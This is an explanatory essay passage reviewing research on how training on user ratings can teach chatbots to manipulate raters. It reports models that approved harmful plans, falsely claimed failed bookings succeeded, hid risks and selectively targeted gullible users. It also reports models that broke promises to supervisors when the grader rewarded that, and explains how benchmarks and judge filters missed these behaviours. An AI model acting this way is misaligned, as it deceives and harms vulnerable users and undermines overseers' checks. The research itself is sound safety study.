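The difference in ratings could still come from which users choose to rate. Suppose 80 percent of users are satisfied with each kind of conversation, ordinary and potentially disempowering. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied users to rate ordinary conversations, perhaps because they want to report an error, 67 percent of those ratings will be positive. If both groups are equally likely to rate potentially disempowering conversations, 80 percent of those ratings will be positive. The potentially disempowering conversations would then look more popular even though users liked both kinds equally.

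Anthropic cautions that users who submit ratings may not be typical of Claude's users, and that the data probably contain too many very good and very bad conversations. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer the user liked. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that questioned their beliefs or left the decision to them. To find out, a company would have to vary the replies at random and ask everyone who received one to rate it.

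Users gave a thumbs up much less often than the baseline when the conversation contained signs that they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. Still, the finding suggests that a later rating can correct one given too early.

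But when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, their ratings stayed above the baseline. Someone who thinks Claude has uncovered a conspiracy against them will regard the conversation as a success, possibly for years. Waiting longer to ask for a rating doesn't help if the user never discovers the mistake, so a company needs another way to check whether the answer was true.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses to select among the answers. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of selected answers that supported disempowerment.

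This reward model was therefore less biased toward such answers than the thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. It still didn't discourage them, even though Claude could often offer alternatives. The researchers chose synthetic prompts to provoke the problem, so the experiment can't show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

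## Experiments in which models learn to influence their raters

Anthropic's data show which conversations users liked, but not how a model would change if a company trained it on those ratings for many rounds. An experiment on real people would be expensive, and unethical if the model might encourage them to use drugs or steal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, to earn better ratings.

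### How the experiment worked

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 openings for conversations of one or two exchanges. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence. In the advice setting, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In other settings, they asked the chatbot to book a flight or a restaurant table, or asked about politics.

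A language model also produced the ratings. It read the conversation and a description of what the user wanted, then predicted the user's rating from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues call users *gameable* if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means. In these descriptions, gameable users with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, while other users with the same problem wanted it to tell them not to overspend.

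Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model responds to 160 openings from each environment, such as therapy conversations about gambling.
2. The simulated users rate the conversations.
3. The ten best-rated conversations count as thumbs up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs down. The other 140 are discarded.
4. KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs ratings, updates the model, and the next round begins with new openings.

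### What the model learned

When every user was gameable, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever. In the political setting, the model learned to agree with users however extreme their views were.

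In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. They gave lower ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. Its instructions made these tactics easier to find by pointing out that users wouldn't know about an error unless the model mentioned it.

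In the advice setting, the model learned to leave out the risks of what users were considering, which made users more likely to go ahead. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

Training also increased harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model, although all the models tested are small by current standards.

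### How 2 percent of users can be enough

Most people with a gambling problem probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with different proportions of gameable users. Even at the lowest proportion, 2 percent, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could tell the groups apart because each opening included notes on the user, like those a chatbot with memory might keep. The notes on gameable users described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The original model advised nearly everyone well, but its answers varied. When a slightly more approving answer went to a gameable user, it got a better rating and was more likely to count as a thumbs up. The next version was then more approving toward users with similar notes, and some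 of its answers were even more approving than those it had been trained on. Approving answers to other users got poor ratings, so training discouraged them.

The other 98 percent of users don't prevent this, as an invented example shows. Suppose cautious answers please 30 percent of gameable users and 70 percent of the rest, while encouraging answers please 90 percent of gameable users and 10 percent of the rest.

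| Who gets encouraging answers | Gameable users pleased | Other users pleased | All users pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Everybody | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Only gameable users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower ratings. Encouraging only gameable users raises overall satisfaction by 1.2 points. Everyone else gets the same answers as before, so their ratings don't count against this strategy. Backdoors can survive large amounts of clean data for the same reason.

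Keeping only the best-rated conversations can further amplify a small group's influence. Two percent of 160 conversations is about three. If those three get the highest ratings, they make up almost a third of the ten thumbs-up examples.

The model also has to recognize gameable users accurately. If $p$ is their share of all users, $h$ the fraction of them it recognizes, and $e$ the fraction of other users it mistakes for them, targeting raises the average rating when

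$$p\,h\,G > (1-p)\,e\,L$$

where $G$ is the gain from encouraging a gameable user and $L$ is the loss from encouraging anyone else. Both are 60 points in the example. With $p$ at 2 percent and every gameable user recognized, the model can mistake only about 2 percent of the others before targeting stops paying.

The researchers also tested less obvious cues. When the notes differed only in whether users liked red or blue, the model learned to target the right group faster than when the notes described users as gullible. When both groups had identical openings, gameable users could be identified only from the rest of the conversation. In that test, the model behaved harmfully toward 75 percent of gameable users and 20 percent of the others.

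However, half the users in these tests were gameable. If only 2 percent were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, targeting in the example would gain 0.9 points and lose 11.8, so training would discourage it. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on the share of gameable users. Even so, their 2 percent result is convincing only for groups that are easy to recognize.

### Why average scores hide the harm

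If the model harms every gameable user and nobody else, 98 percent of its conversations are harmless. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. In an A/B test, the 1.2-point rise in satisfaction would count as an improvement.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues used two tests of flattery. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the other measures whether it praises a poem more when the user says they like it. A third test measured how often the model completed sentences with toxic language. Training often left these scores unchanged even when every user was gameable. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

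The harmful behavior sometimes spread beyond the setting in which the model had learned it. For example, a model trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings. The tests missed the problem at least partly because they covered other things. A better test would use conversations like those in training, including the notes on users, and give separate results for different groups.

### Safety training and filtering

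The researchers tried adding conventional safety data, made from people's judgments of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. Even when these data made up 75 percent of each round's training examples, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the flattery and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might conclude that the safety training had worked.

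Filtering was somewhat more effective. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to flag conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, then removed those conversations. They also tried giving GPT-4o-mini detailed principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and using the flagged conversations as thumbs-down examples. These methods often reduced harm, but none was consistently best.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model could still become harmful by training on borderline ones. The judge may leave in an answer that is only slightly too approving, and rewarding that answer makes the next version of the model more approving.

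In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this, although its input included the error and its instructions listed hiding errors from users as an example of deception. Filtering had removed one way to avoid a bad rating, but users still gave the model bad ratings for admitting an error. A developer could instead stop penalizing honest reports of failure.

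### Larger models aren't always safer

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. In the advice setting, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and one trained language model replied, "Go for it!", but it advised a cautious new parent to consider other ways of relieving stress.

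The researchers measured how much more harmful the answers to gameable users were than the answers to others. This gap decreased with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but increased in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

In the therapy setting, the model was told that it was a therapist and given an explicit description of the user's vulnerability. In the advice setting, the model was a general chatbot and had to infer from the user's writing style that they wanted approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the advice chatbot a therapist's role, larger models were no longer more harmful. Adding explicit descriptions of users and removing the difference in writing style brought the results close to those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle hints.

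Safety training offered some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots. But a model's behavior before the experiment didn't show how well protected it was. Three versions of the Qwen model started with no gap between the groups, but the smallest ended up with a much larger gap than the others. Of seven existing safety benchmarks, only a flattery test clearly predicted which models would become more harmful, and only in the advice setting.

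The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Williams's method kept the top 10 of 160 conversations as thumbs-up examples. If 1 percent of answers are harmful and get the best ratings, this selection raises their share to 16 percent of those examples. GRPO has no such step, so a model that is initially reluctant to give harmful answers may take longer to learn to give them. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly, and they used older models, so their results can't show how current frontier models would behave.

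### Simulated users and real ones

Real people may be harder to manipulate than these simulated users, who rated answers according to a one-line description of what they wanted. A person with a gambling problem may want encouragement one day and resent it the next. Real users can also ask a friend, check whether a booking exists, or stop using the chatbot.

Real feedback is also much scarcer than in the experiment, which had a rating for every conversation. Users of Meta AI leave a heart on only about 0.1 percent of messages. If gameable users account for 2 percent of a million messages and react at that rate, they leave only 20 hearts. That might be too few for a model to learn to recognize these users, unless they click more readily than others or the product has billions of messages.

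In other ways, the experiment may understate the risk. Its conversations were very short, while a chatbot with memory may talk to the same person for months and learn which kinds of praise they respond to. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became too unstable for the model's behavior to get much more harmful. They expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

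Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which real people rated answers to factual and coding questions. Preference tuning made models better at convincing the raters that wrong answers were right. The raters were paid annotators, about whom models usually have no information. Users reveal much more about themselves, so Williams and colleagues expect them to be easier to exploit. But Wen's study tested whether raters mistook wrong answers for right ones, and doesn't show that a chatbot could learn to encourage someone's addiction.

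Evidence from products is only suggestive. The researchers note that the best-known cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Nobody has shown that this training caused the behavior.

Researchers can study how models manipulate people without training a model to exploit them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change people's beliefs and decisions. Running similar experiments before and after training a model on user ratings would test Williams's findings more directly, though they would need limits on what the model could encourage.

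### Models that side with their grader

A model could learn that gullible users rate approving answers highly without knowing that the ratings affect its training. It could also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this general tendency, called *reward-seeking*, in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The graders were code-scoring programs, not deployed users.

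Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader's preferences match everyone else's, so researchers gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader, the first will use single quotation marks and the second will use double ones.

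Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others.

The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With those preferences reversed, it broke its promise 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

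This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. But it comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues caution that the tendency may vary with the situation. Training on thumbs ratings might not produce it, but if it did, the model would give users what they reward even when that harms them, because the users are also the graders.

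None of these experiments shows that a model intends to control its future training. In Williams's experiment, the update makes well-rated behavior more likely whether or not the model knows there will be another round. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed. A model that accepted worse ratings now to influence how developers trained its successor would be better evidence of such an intention.

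Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning their trained model wrote before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and in rare cases it described wanting control over the user. But the instructions repeatedly told the model to explain its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer. Even if the reasoning is accurate, these passages concern influence over a user, not over training.

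### Whose preferences should count

In most of Williams's settings, the simulated users had fixed preferences, and the model exploited them. A chatbot could also change what people want, much as a recommender can shift its users' tastes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether a system should then serve the preferences people had before the change or the ones they have after it.

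In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently hates them and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it would turn him into a believer, who would rate each later one +100. If the system shows him nothing, his ratings stay at zero. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them comes out ahead from the third conspiracy theory onward, so it will convert him. The general formula for the total is

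$$\sum_t R_\theta(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action at time $t$, and $R_\theta$ is how someone in state of mind $\theta$ would rate it. The formula doesn't specify which $\theta$ to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a problem with each.

| Standard for judging the system | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please, as with Bob. |
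| Their final preferences | Once converted, Bob approves even of the first conspiracy theory. |
| Their initial preferences | If Bob starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one, even if he would have changed his mind. |
| The preferences they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them in unwanted ways. |
| Their current preferences, with any influence on them forbidden | This also rules out welcome influence, and the system may be able to do almost nothing. |
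| Their reaction to the next action only | Clickbait gets a good immediate reaction, and the system can't plan ahead. |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and satisfying it may still change the person. |
| Every state of mind the person could reach must prefer the system to no system | Often only doing nothing passes. |

Serving initial preferences can also change people, though it might seem the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will lead him to become a poet and remain one anyway.

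The strictest standard, in the last row of the table, would allow a tutor to change a student's interests if the student would approve both before and after. It wouldn't let the system show Bob conspiracy theories. But if Bob already believed in them and the system would show them by default, it wouldn't let the system withhold them either. What the standard allows therefore depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is hard to define for a product people use every day.

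Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary preference tuning to serving final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. A thumbs up also comes after the answer. To apply most of the other standards, a company would need to know what users wanted before the conversation, or what they would have wanted without it. It could ask them in advance, but that wouldn't settle what to do when they change their minds. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. The assistant can follow only one of these requests, and a thumbs up after the meal arrives wouldn't show that it had followed the right one.
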